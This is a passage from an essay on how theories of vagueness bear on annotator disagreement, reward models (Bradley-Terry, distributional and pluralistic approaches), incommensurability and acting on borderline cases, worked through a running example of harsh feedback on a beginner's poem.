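Neither task requires a theory of vagueness, because both concern what people say. The 55 per cent describes raters' answers, not the degree to which version 50 is cruel or the probability that it is. A supervaluationist also can't read it as the share of admissible boundaries on which version 50 is cruel, because raters might all favour the same one. Predicting each rater separately fits MacFarlane's expressivism, on which two raters can have different plans without either having missed a fact. But an epistemicist can use the same predictions and say that the system has learned which raters will be wrong.

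A system can also predict that raters will split without predicting anyone's answer. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested this on arguments about political and religious topics, for which four annotators had identified the underlying values, such as personal security or caring for others. Models trained to flag disagreement directly scored between 0.65 and 0.80 on a measure that combines how many of their warnings were right with how many of the real splits they caught. Models that first predicted each annotator's answers and then compared them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the direct method, because the researchers could balance the training data only for that method.

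These results are evidence that something about the argument causes the disagreement, because the text would hardly help to predict splits that came only from tired raters clicking the wrong button. The cause could still be that some arguments are hard to understand and people misread them.

### Letting raters accept both answers

Each of these methods starts from a rating form that allows only one answer. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out that an item can have more than one correct response if the task is ambiguous or vague. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), they call this "rating indeterminacy" and recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

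A rater of version 50 could then choose yes, no, or both. The choice matters because very different groups of raters can produce the same vote. In each row below, the raters who would accept both answers tick yes half the time when the form makes them choose:

| Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Forced vote | Raters who accept yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 0 | 55–45 | 55 |
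| 30 | 20 | 50 | 55–45 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 55–45 | 100 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets this out mathematically. In its model, each rater has a stable set of answers that she would endorse whenever she was careful. One table of probabilities describes how lapses of attention distort that set, and another describes how she picks a single answer from the resulting set. Applying both tables to the stable sets gives the vote. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when nobody makes mistakes, the vote reveals the stable sets only if the form has a separate option for every set that a rater might endorse. Here, it would be enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

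Guerdan and colleagues focus mainly on "judges", language models that developers use in place of human raters. Suppose that people and a judge both find yes and no equally reasonable for a hundred borderline notes. If people tick yes to be on the safe side and the judge always answers no, they will seem to disagree completely. Developers who test judges on forced answers could then reject one whose views match people's exactly. In simulations, these differences in forced answers often distorted the choice of a judge more than raters' mistakes did. Raters' mistakes affect the comparison for every judge, but judges differ in how they answer when forced to choose.

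The paper's practical example uses Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity by people. The data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so nobody knows how many of the raters in it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human raters on whether to suppress a comment in 61 per cent of cases, and Mistral Small in 6 per cent. If 40 per cent would have, the figures are 42 and 100 per cent. Both models are old now, but the problem doesn't depend on them, because which one is the better judge depends on a number that the rating form never collected. The published version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31 per cent worse than the one selected using sets of answers.

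More detailed instructions can help with part of this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that rubrics, which tell a judge what to look for, may remove ambiguity but still leave vagueness.

Accepting both answers fits Wright's view that nothing has settled whether version 50 is cruel, so both verdicts are open. It also suits a supervaluationist, who can let raters choose any answer that is true on some admissible boundary. Neither should call both answers *correct*, since version 50 would then be both cruel and not cruel. It is better to call both answers "reasonable". An epistemicist can accept this too, because she thinks careful people can reasonably give either answer although one is false. Developers can therefore use the method without adopting any of these views, but they have to stop treating every minority vote as an error.

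### The same raters on another day

Asking the same raters again is a simple way to learn more about a split. Suppose 55 per cent say yes on Monday and 55 per cent say yes on Friday. If they all have settled views, hardly anyone will have changed their answer. If each rater has a 55 per cent chance of saying yes each time, about half will have changed theirs. Telling these cases apart requires records of each person's answers, because the totals are the same in both.

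Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students in two separate sessions whether 132 items belonged to certain categories, such as whether chess is a sport. The students often changed their answers. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed several of the inconsistencies to students who used different criteria in the two sessions. These students need not have made a mistake either time. One of them might have thought first about whether chess is a competition and later about whether it is physically strenuous.

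These categories were not evaluative. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported no known earlier work on hate speech that had checked whether annotators were consistent with themselves. It argued that such checks are particularly useful for subjective questions. People can disagree about the best flavour of ice cream without being careless, but someone who names a different favourite every time may not be paying attention. This argument is less convincing for borderline cases, where a rater may change her answer because she can see that either would do.

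It therefore helps to ask what raters think of their earlier answers. Leonardelli and colleagues describe VariErr, a dataset designed to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. They then each judged whether every label and its explanation were valid, including their own, which produced 7,732 judgements about 1,933 explanations. If an annotator rejects her own earlier label, it was probably a slip, but if she stands by it and the others accept it too, calling it an error is hard to justify. The design would work equally well for "cruel", although a rater might defend a careless answer because she had already written a reason for it.

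### Different criteria and different cut-offs

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, divide disagreement about categories into two kinds. In what they call ambiguity, people disagree over whether hiking is a sport because they use different criteria, such as how strenuous an activity is or whether it has rules. In what they call vagueness, people use the same criterion but disagree about how strenuous a sport has to be. Their statistical model sorts people into groups that order the items in the same way, then estimates where each person draws the line. They found evidence of both kinds in eight everyday categories.

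We could do the same with the feedback if we added notes that differ in more than harshness. Raters who focus on harm would rank a devastating but well-meant note above a mildly spiteful one, and raters who focus on intentions would do the opposite. Raters who rank the notes the same way but start saying yes at different versions have different cut-offs. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* uses a similar distinction to compare age groups and stresses that people can use vague terms differently without being wrong.

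This method separates vagueness from ambiguity, but not from a difference in values. A rater may start saying yes at version 40 because the word leaves her free to draw the line there, or because she firmly believes that nobody should treat a beginner that harshly. The model would record the same cut-off in either case.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The annotators disagreed about 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts. They also disagreed about 950 test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6 per cent) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper interprets this as a sign of real disagreement about a threshold of severity. That seems plausible, since careless clicks should be more evenly spread, but more than half of the splits were of other kinds.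 We would also expect splits to cluster near a threshold if the annotators had firm but different moral views about severity.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether texts expressed stigma and agreed exactly on 62 per cent of items. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of them, and agreement fell to 39 per cent. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7 per cent of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. The Dawid and Skene model would probably have given the new annotator a high error rate. But the other two had already worked on the task, and their agreement might reflect habits they picked up together.

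### Discussing disagreements and labelling their causes

The team in the stigma study dealt with disagreements through several rounds of discussion and adjudication, and revised the guidelines as a result. This is common practice, but annotators can reach agreement for different reasons. Someone may have corrected an error by pointing out a sentence the others had missed or explaining a phrase they did not know. The annotators may also have chosen a cutoff for the word because they needed one, as MacFarlane's theory would predict, and so made the word more precise for their own purposes.

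Separate discussions could help distinguish discovery from convention. If ten groups of raters discussed the feedback without contact between groups and all moved the boundary to version 46, they would probably have found a consideration that most people had overlooked. If one group settled on 42, another on 47 and a third on 53, convention would be the better explanation. An epistemicist could still say that at most one group was right.

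Unlike most such datasets, *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers reasoning in toxic comments, records why its annotators disagreed. They answered several questions about each comment, and their answers were identical for between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. They then corrected errors and marked some differences as "orthogonal", meaning that they considered both answers correct. If we count these as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of comments for every question after the corrections. A large part of the apparent disagreement therefore came from errors or from answers that were compatible.

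The annotators classed most of what remained as subjective. Usually they had interpreted a comment differently but recognised that the other interpretation was also valid. In other cases they fundamentally disagreed with the other annotator's interpretation. This difference is close to Dougherty's distinction between failing to agree and disagreeing.

These labels separate errors from other disagreements better than vote counts can. They are less helpful for finding vagueness, because a valid alternative interpretation may result from an ambiguous comment, an unclear threshold or different values. The labels are also annotators' opinions about their own disagreements, and someone who dislikes conflict may call a colleague's answer valid when she thinks it is wrong.

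### Differences between groups of raters

Some disagreements follow social lines. According to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), earlier researchers found that African American and LGBTQ raters rated items from Civil Comments as more toxic than did a control group from neither category. But shared experience clearly did not end disagreement in another study the paper mentions, which covered 20,000 tweets. Agreement was low (0.25, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect) even among raters who had experienced online harassment. HateCheck's annotators reached 0.93 on the same measure, though they had two levels to choose from instead of four, which makes agreement easier.

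Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tested a questionnaire on 170 people who labelled hate speech, and found that their labels were related to differences in age and personality, among other things. In Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues' *Label from Somewhere* (2026), 30 crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts and said which parts of their background had influenced them. Five also gave interviews. Different parts of a person's background mattered for different texts, and some people became less certain or changed their minds. The study shows that people can connect their judgements with their lives, but because the researchers had asked them to look for a connection, it doesn't show that their backgrounds caused the judgements.

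Group averages are a poor guide to individuals. In the 2025 competition, the winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier answers greatly improved predictions of her later ones, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller kind of model, however, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. A rater's judgments of twenty other notes seem to predict how she will use "cruel" better than her age does, though her age is somewhat informative.

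Groups of raters can also disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a comment contains a coded insult that mainly its targets recognise. They will call it toxic, most other raters won't, and the majority will be wrong because they missed the insult. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, warn that majority voting can discard the answers of those who know most about the matter. They deny that disagreement is useful only for subjective questions. Even an epistemicist therefore has a reason to keep minority votes, since the minority may have noticed something that bears on the right answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that only *relevant* disagreement deserves this protection, so developers still have to work out why people disagree.

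### Telling vagueness from a difference in values

Repeating the question and asking about the opposite answer would together reveal more than either does alone. Suppose that a rater says yes to version 50. A week later we ask her again, and then show her a "no" from another careful rater, with reasons. Roughly, we should expect this:

| Why she said yes | Her answer a week later | Her reaction to the "no" |
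|---|---|---|
| A slip | probably no | agrees with it |
| A missing fact | yes, until she learns the fact | agrees once it supplies the fact |
| Vagueness | yes or no | finds it as reasonable as her own |
| A firm moral view | yes | thinks it is wrong |

The last two rows matter most for developers who have already corrected slips and supplied the facts. If 90 of the hundred raters belong in the third row, the 55–45 vote is little evidence of anyone's values. If 90 belong in the fourth, the dispute is moral, and defining "cruel" more precisely would only mean taking a side.

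Some raters will not fit into one row. Like Raffman's speakers who drew a sharp line between two colours, a rater may stick to her answer about version 50 without a moral view behind it. Another may find both answers reasonable because she is torn between two moral principles, even though she thinks "cruel" is perfectly clear once she has chosen between them.

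## Learning from comparisons when neither answer is clearly better

To avoid some of these difficulties, developers often show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better, so that nobody has to say where "good" begins. A rater who starts saying "cruel" at version 40 and one who starts at version 60 will still agree that version 51 is crueller than version 50, since it is harsher and otherwise the same.

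This works well as long as the answers differ in only one way. Suppose a chatbot writes two notes to the beginner. The blunt note shows him how to fix the poem's rhythm but hurts his feelings. The warm note is encouraging but gives hardly any advice. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer the blunt note and 45 prefer the warm one.

### Turning votes into scores

Reward models usually learn from such votes through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

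P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 3 has about a 95 per cent chance. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds in the vote. A 55–45 vote for the blunt note therefore puts its score ln(55/45), or about 0.20, above the other note's. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

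The same 0.20 fits very different groups of raters. All hundred may be nearly indifferent, each choosing the blunt note 55 per cent of the time, or 55 may always choose the blunt note because they think the warm one is useless, while the other 45 never choose it because they think the blunt one is brutal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score will send the blunt note every time. Hardly anyone in the first group would mind, but 45 raters in the second would object strongly.

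A model that scores answers also has to treat one answer as better or both as equally good, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that systems designed to maximise a score therefore cannot identify choices in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

### A slightly improved note

Some comparatives are vague, although "taller than" is precise even though "tall" isn't. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. Size, importance in the landscape and technological achievement all count, but nothing settles how much each counts. Even "redder than" can be indeterminate when one patch is a reddish purple and the other a reddish orange.

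The small-improvement argument is meant to show that the blunt note and the warm one need not be equally good just because someone can't choose between them. Suppose the chatbot adds one more helpful example to the blunt note, which clearly improves it. If the two notes were equally good before, the improved blunt note must be better than the warm one. Yet many people who couldn't choose before still can't. So, according to the argument, the original notes were not equally good.

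Wang applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, he would presumably be just as torn.

One possible explanation is that the notes have an exact ranking that people can't see. The improved note may then be better than the other even if someone doesn't judge it to be. The original notes might even have been equal, since a person who can't recognise exact equality won't notice when a small change ends it. On this explanation, the argument is evidence only about people's judgement of the notes.

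Another explanation is that "better" is vague. Suppose the blunt note scores 7 for usefulness and 3 for kindness, the warm note scores 3 and 7, and usefulness may count for anything from 40 to 60 per cent of the total. The blunt note wins by 5.4 to 4.6 at 60 per cent and loses by the same amount at 40 per cent. Raising its usefulness to 7.5 changes neither result, but raising it to 10 makes it better on every weighting in that range. With the original scores, it is true on every weighting that the blunt note is better, worse or equal, but it is unsettled which of the three holds, as with Fine's boundaries.

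Ruth Chang gives a third explanation, that two things can be "on a par". This is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and two things can remain on a par even after one is slightly improved. On this view, a rater who says that the notes are on a par has reached a verdict and isn't missing a fact about which is better.

### Broome's collapsing principle

Broome argues for vagueness by comparing one fixed item with a graded series. Here, the fixed item can be the warm note, and the series can be blunt notes ordered from most to least useful. The first blunt notes are better than the warm note, the last are worse, and neither seems better in a zone between them. Broome asks whether, in this zone, it is *false* that either note is better, which he calls hard indeterminacy, or neither true nor false, which he calls soft indeterminacy. Parity is a kind of hard indeterminacy.

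His argument against combining a hard zone with vague edges depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. For a blunt note at the upper edge of the zone, it is false that the warm note is better. If the edge is vague, it is also not false that the blunt note is better. By the collapsing principle, the blunt note is then better, so it was not at a vague edge. A hard zone must therefore have perfectly sharp edges, and anyone who finds that incredible should conclude that the whole zone is vague.

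To defend the principle, Broome imagines having to name a new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. The candidates are Exe and Wye. Wye is definitely not greater than Exe, but the claim that Exe is greater than Wye isn't false. The suburb should obviously be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be obvious unless Exe were greater.

That last step is doubtful. Someone choosing between an envelope containing £10 and one containing either £10 or £20 should take the second, but it doesn't follow that the second contains more. This example involves ignorance rather than vagueness, but it shows that it can be obvious which option to choose even when it's unclear how the options rank.

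Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the principle dubious. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, describes one of Carlson's counterexamples. Alf and Beth are equally good in every respect except rhetoric, where Alf is slightly better, and it is indeterminate whether rhetoric counts towards being a good philosopher. Beth is definitely not a better philosopher than Alf, but it seems indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome replies that the example assumes the sort of indeterminacy that his principle rules out. This reply doesn't settle the dispute, because the principle can't be the only evidence that Carlson's case is impossible.

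Elson avoids the stand-off with sets of tall men. Folders of feedback work just as well. Say that one folder is "harder" than another if it contains more cruel notes:

- The first folder contains ten clearly cruel notes.
- The second contains ten clearly cruel notes and version 50.
- The third contains eleven clearly cruel notes.

It is false that the first folder is harder than the second, and not false that the second is harder than the first. The collapsing principle implies that the second is harder, so version 50 must be cruel. But it is also false that the second is harder than the third, and not false that the third is harder than the second. By the same principle, the third is harder, so version 50 cannot be cruel.

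This seems a serious problem for a principle that Broome intended to cover all comparatives. *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases*, a reply to Elson, argues that the principle is compatible with borderline cases after all, but is still implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version to avoid the usual counterexamples. An epistemicist can easily accept Broome's version. She thinks every comparison is either true or false, so for her "not false" just means "true", and the principle adds nothing new.

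Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends Broome's conclusion without relying on his principle, arguing that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about such comparisons. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out other kinds of incommensurability, and offers a model that allows both. On this model, some blunt notes could be on a par with the warm note while others are borderline cases of parity.

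### Parity and small steps

Chang's main argument for parity also uses a series. Applied to the feedback, the series starts with a blunt note that contains no useful advice. This note is clearly worse than the warm one, so the two are comparable. Making a note very slightly more useful should not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Enough of these small improvements lead to the original blunt note, so it must be comparable with the warm one too. Since it is not better, worse or equal, the two must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

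The middle step closely resembles premise 2 of the sorites paradox, and Elson has written a separate paper on whether the argument is a sorites. If it is, parity needs other support. Parity does fit one feature of hard choices well. Wang agrees with Chang that people can come to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. MacFarlane says something similar about borderline cases, where a rater settles a plan she had left open. But someone who thinks that "better" is vague can also say that the student settled on one of several weightings he could have adopted.

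### A rating experiment

Developers could test the small-improvement argument by having the raters compare the improved blunt note with both the original and the warm note. Suppose 95 out of 100 prefer it to the original, which is a score difference of ln(95/5), or 2.94. If a single score for each note explains the votes, this difference adds to the original's 0.20 lead over the warm note. The improved note should then lead the warm one by 3.14, and about 96 out of 100 raters should prefer it.

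If only 58 do, the Bradley-Terry formula fails for these three notes. This counts against a tie with equal random noise in every comparison, but not against every kind of tie, because raters may be much less erratic when they compare two nearly identical notes than when they compare notes of different kinds. So the developers should also repeat each comparison on several days and test a much more useful version of the blunt note. They could let raters answer "equally good" or "neither is better, but they aren't equal". They should first give raters any facts that might settle the matter, such as whether beginners who get blunt feedback keep writing.

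| Explanation | The original pair, asked again | Improved blunt note against the warm note | Much more useful blunt note against the warm note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie and random noise | answers vary | blunt note gains an advantage, clearer with repetition | blunt note wins easily |
| Firm, opposed preferences | same answers | nearly the same split | some raters still refuse |
| Hidden ranking, vagueness or parity | hesitation | still hesitation | blunt note wins |

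The strongest evidence against a tie would come from raters who choose neither note in the original pair, and still choose neither both when only the blunt note is improved and when only the warm one is. A rater who thought the originals equal should prefer the improved note each time.

The experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations in the last row. All three allow small improvements to leave a rater undecided until one is large enough to convince her. Asking raters to explain themselves would help only a little. Someone who believes in parity should say confidently that neither note is better, while someone who thinks there is a hidden ranking should say that she doesn't know. But people say "neither is better" casually, and a confident rater might still be wrong about whether there is a hidden ranking. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably use an answer such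 as "incommensurable", because distinguishing it from uncertainty and indifference takes conceptual training.

According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), raters generally can't mark two answers as incomparable in the datasets developers use for alignment. Some datasets include ties, but a tie can mean either that the rater judged the answers equal or that the rater had some other reason for not choosing.

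### Hidden context and the Borda count

The first reward models designed to represent a range of scores came from a more general concern about missing information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' answers but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include who the rater is, which instructions she followed, or a lapse of attention.

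Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that asks students whether its admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most of its customers are well off and would rather see something else. Suppose 80 per cent are well off, and mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of them by 1 point but raises it by 20 points for each of the others. Mentioning the grant would then raise the average benefit by 3.2 points, but students would vote against it by 80 to 20. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

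They also prove what the Bradley-Terry method produces instead, assuming that raters compare every pair equally often. It ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of its rivals. This can reverse a majority vote. Suppose the chatbot adds a compromise note that is fairly useful and fairly kind:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
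|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | blunt | compromise | warm |
| 45 | compromise | warm | blunt |

The blunt note beats each rival by 55 to 45, an average of 55 per cent. The compromise gets 45 per cent against the blunt note but 100 per cent against the warm one, an average of 72.5 per cent. The reward model will therefore score the compromise higher than the blunt note, although most raters prefer the blunt one. Without the warm note in the data, it would score the blunt note higher. So the 0.20 gap from the original 55–45 vote is certain only when no other comparisons affect the two scores.

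The result may be sensible, since nobody ranks the compromise last. But the scores are then a way of settling a dispute, and they needn't match any rater's view of which note is better. Raters can also manipulate the scores. If the 55 falsely ranked the compromise last, its average would drop to 45 per cent and the blunt note would win.

### Predicting a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

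P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

They tested both versions on comparisons from two groups of raters, one choosing the more helpful answer and the other the more harmless. The training data didn't show which instructions applied to each comparison. In the bell-curve version, the answers' text accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness, and 77 per cent when it covered only harmlessness. It accounted for 53 per cent with the combined data, so the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels.

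The researchers then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32.1 per cent when it judged each answer by its average score, and for 13.4 per cent when it used a score near the bottom of the predicted range. Predicting a range therefore helped only with a cautious rule. The fixed-list version was also slightly less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness, at 66.2 per cent against 68.2.

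In this theory, the hidden context always determines whether a rater prefers one answer, prefers the other or finds them equal, so nothing is vague once the context is fixed. A supervaluationist could use the same mathematics by letting the hidden context stand for an admissible weighting of usefulness and kindness. The spread of scores would then describe the vagueness of "better" instead of differences between people, but the model's predictions would not change.

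### Why annotators preferred different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how often such splits occur in data for chatbots. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a pair tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Excluding cases where every annotator reported only a tie or a slight preference, annotators preferred different answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it *significantly* better. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out many of the high-disagreement pairs.

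The researchers read samples of these pairs to identify what caused the disagreement, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common, in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear requests played a part in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in the answers in 14 and 24 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but the annotators didn't give these reasons, and the researchers agreed only moderately about them (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). "Too long" is also vague, so two people may disagree about an answer's length because one likes detail, or because the answer is a borderline case.

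Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could tell these pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed. They treated a small gap between a model's scores for the two answers as a sign of disagreement. On their measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Bradley-Terry models trained on majority verdicts reached 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual vote didn't help. A 55–45 vote should produce a small gap, but a small gap in these models' predictions did not indicate that people would disagree.

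Their own bell-curve model reached 0.615 and 0.582, and predicted individual annotators' preferences about as well as the standard models did. A model that predicted the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These improvements are real but modest, and such a model can't be relied on to find every divisive answer.

Language models that judge answers have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged (73.8 per cent) as in those on which they agreed (73.1 per cent). It called a tie much more often when most annotators had also called one.

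### Several reward functions at once

Another approach trains several reward functions, each with its own complete ranking of answers. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) choose the functions so that the share ranking one answer above another matches the share of raters who do. With twenty functions, eleven would rank the blunt note higher and nine the warm one. The method doesn't require data on which rater gave which answer. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a small set of functions can accurately represent a diverse population.

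An eleven-to-nine split among the functions still doesn't show whether the raters are nearly indifferent or firmly opposed. Comparing the improved note with the warm note would help, because nearly all of the functions should favour the improved note if the raters are nearly indifferent, but not if they are firmly opposed. Even a set of functions that represents everyone accurately may have little effect if the developers end up training the chatbot towards a single answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to respect diversity can fail in this way when several answers are acceptable.

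Wang suggests a different use for a set of reward functions, based on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. Each function would give the objectives slightly different permissible weights. If all the functions favoured the same note, the system would prefer it, and if they disagreed, the system would treat the choice as hard. With weights of 40 to 60 per cent for usefulness, the blunt note and its slightly improved version would both count as hard to compare with the warm one. This passes the small-improvement test, but it is as consistent with vagueness as with incommensurability. It also introduces sharp cutoffs, since the system treats a weight of 40 per cent as permissible and one of 39 per cent as not.

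Developers might learn more about the weights by asking people which considerations matter. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about three divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context. The approach draws partly on Chang's work. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process had represented them well. For the two notes, people could judge whether it is wiser to help a child improve or to help him enjoy writing. They might agree about a discouraged nine-year-old even if they disagree about which note is better in general. However, "wiser" can have borderline cases too.

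### What comparisons leave out

A bell curve does not represent firmly opposed groups well. If 55 raters give the blunt note a high score and 45 give it a low one, the curve peaks in between, where no one scored it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human scores often form clusters or opposite camps. The model it introduces can predict distributions with several peaks, and it did so more often for answers that people disagreed about more.

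Fang and colleagues identify a more basic problem. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the bell-curve formula by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A 55–45 vote fits means 0.18 apart with standard deviations of 1 just as well as means 1.8 apart with standard deviations of 10. More comparisons can show which answers have a wider spread than others, but never how wide any spread is in absolute terms.

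Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds for these are 0 and 1 on the scale of scores. If 98 per cent of raters call the blunt note acceptable and 2 per cent call it good, its mean score is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.24. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2. They prove that two such thresholds are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

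In one test, they trained a small language model on MultiPref and checked how often it preferred the right answer on the RewardBench benchmark. Versions with thresholds scored between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent, against 71.7 for Bradley-Terry and 73.2 for an ordinary bell-curve model. The advantage did not always hold on a second benchmark, where one of the versions with thresholds scored 58.2 per cent and Bradley-Terry scored 59.3.

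Other reward models, and language models acting as judges, answered the extra yes-or-no questions. The spread the method recovers may therefore reflect how hard those models' scores are to predict as well as how much people disagree. Human raters could answer the questions instead, but "acceptable" and "good" are vague, and raters who agree about every comparison may still set different thresholds for each word.

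## Acting on a borderline case

A chatbot still has to either send version 50 or not, however well a reward model represents the raters' disagreement, and a teacher faces the same choice. If the theories of vagueness imply different choices, people have a practical reason to care which theory is true.

### Attitudes to a borderline claim

An epistemicist can treat "version 50 is cruel" like any other claim that might be true. She may be 50 per cent confident in it and 50 per cent confident in its denial, as she would be about a coin that has landed out of sight. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, compares this attitude with the ones that suit other theories. (This is the Williams who worked on ontic vagueness with Barnes, not Williamson the epistemicist.)

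Williams thinks that if borderline statements are neither true nor false, someone who knows this should have no confidence in either a borderline claim or its denial, because she knows that neither is true. If truth comes in degrees and version 50 is cruel to degree 0.6, she should be 60 per cent confident that it is cruel. A few philosophers think that borderline statements are both true and false, so they should be fully confident in both the claim and its denial.

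She could also have a range of credences, say from 40 to 60 per cent. Susanna Rinard interprets such a range as indeterminacy in what the person believes. That interpretation suits a supervaluationist, who can believe that version 50 is cruel on the boundaries that make it cruel and disbelieve it on the others.

The attitudes don't correspond exactly to the theories, though. Barnes and Ross Cameron think that it can be indeterminate today whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, and that people should still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. Williams considers this the most promising way to treat moral indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, because it doesn't require moral words to be plastic. So someone who thinks that morality itself leaves the teacher's question open might still be 50 per cent confident that she may send the note.

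### What an answer would be worth

Suppose sending version 50 is worth 10 if it is not cruel and −10 if it is, and withholding it is worth 0. At even odds, sending has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, so the teacher has no reason to prefer either option. If an infallible adviser told her the answer first, she would send the note if it wasn't cruel and withhold it if it was. Her expected value would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the answer is worth 5 to her.

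With these payoffs, the value of a perfect answer is ten times the smaller of the two probabilities, so overconfidence can lead a developer to undervalue it. The calculation that treated every rater as 70 per cent accurate gave a 99.98 per cent probability that version 50 is cruel, and a developer who believed that would value the answer at only 0.002. The calculation that assumed less accurate raters gave a probability of 69 per cent, which makes the answer worth 3.1.

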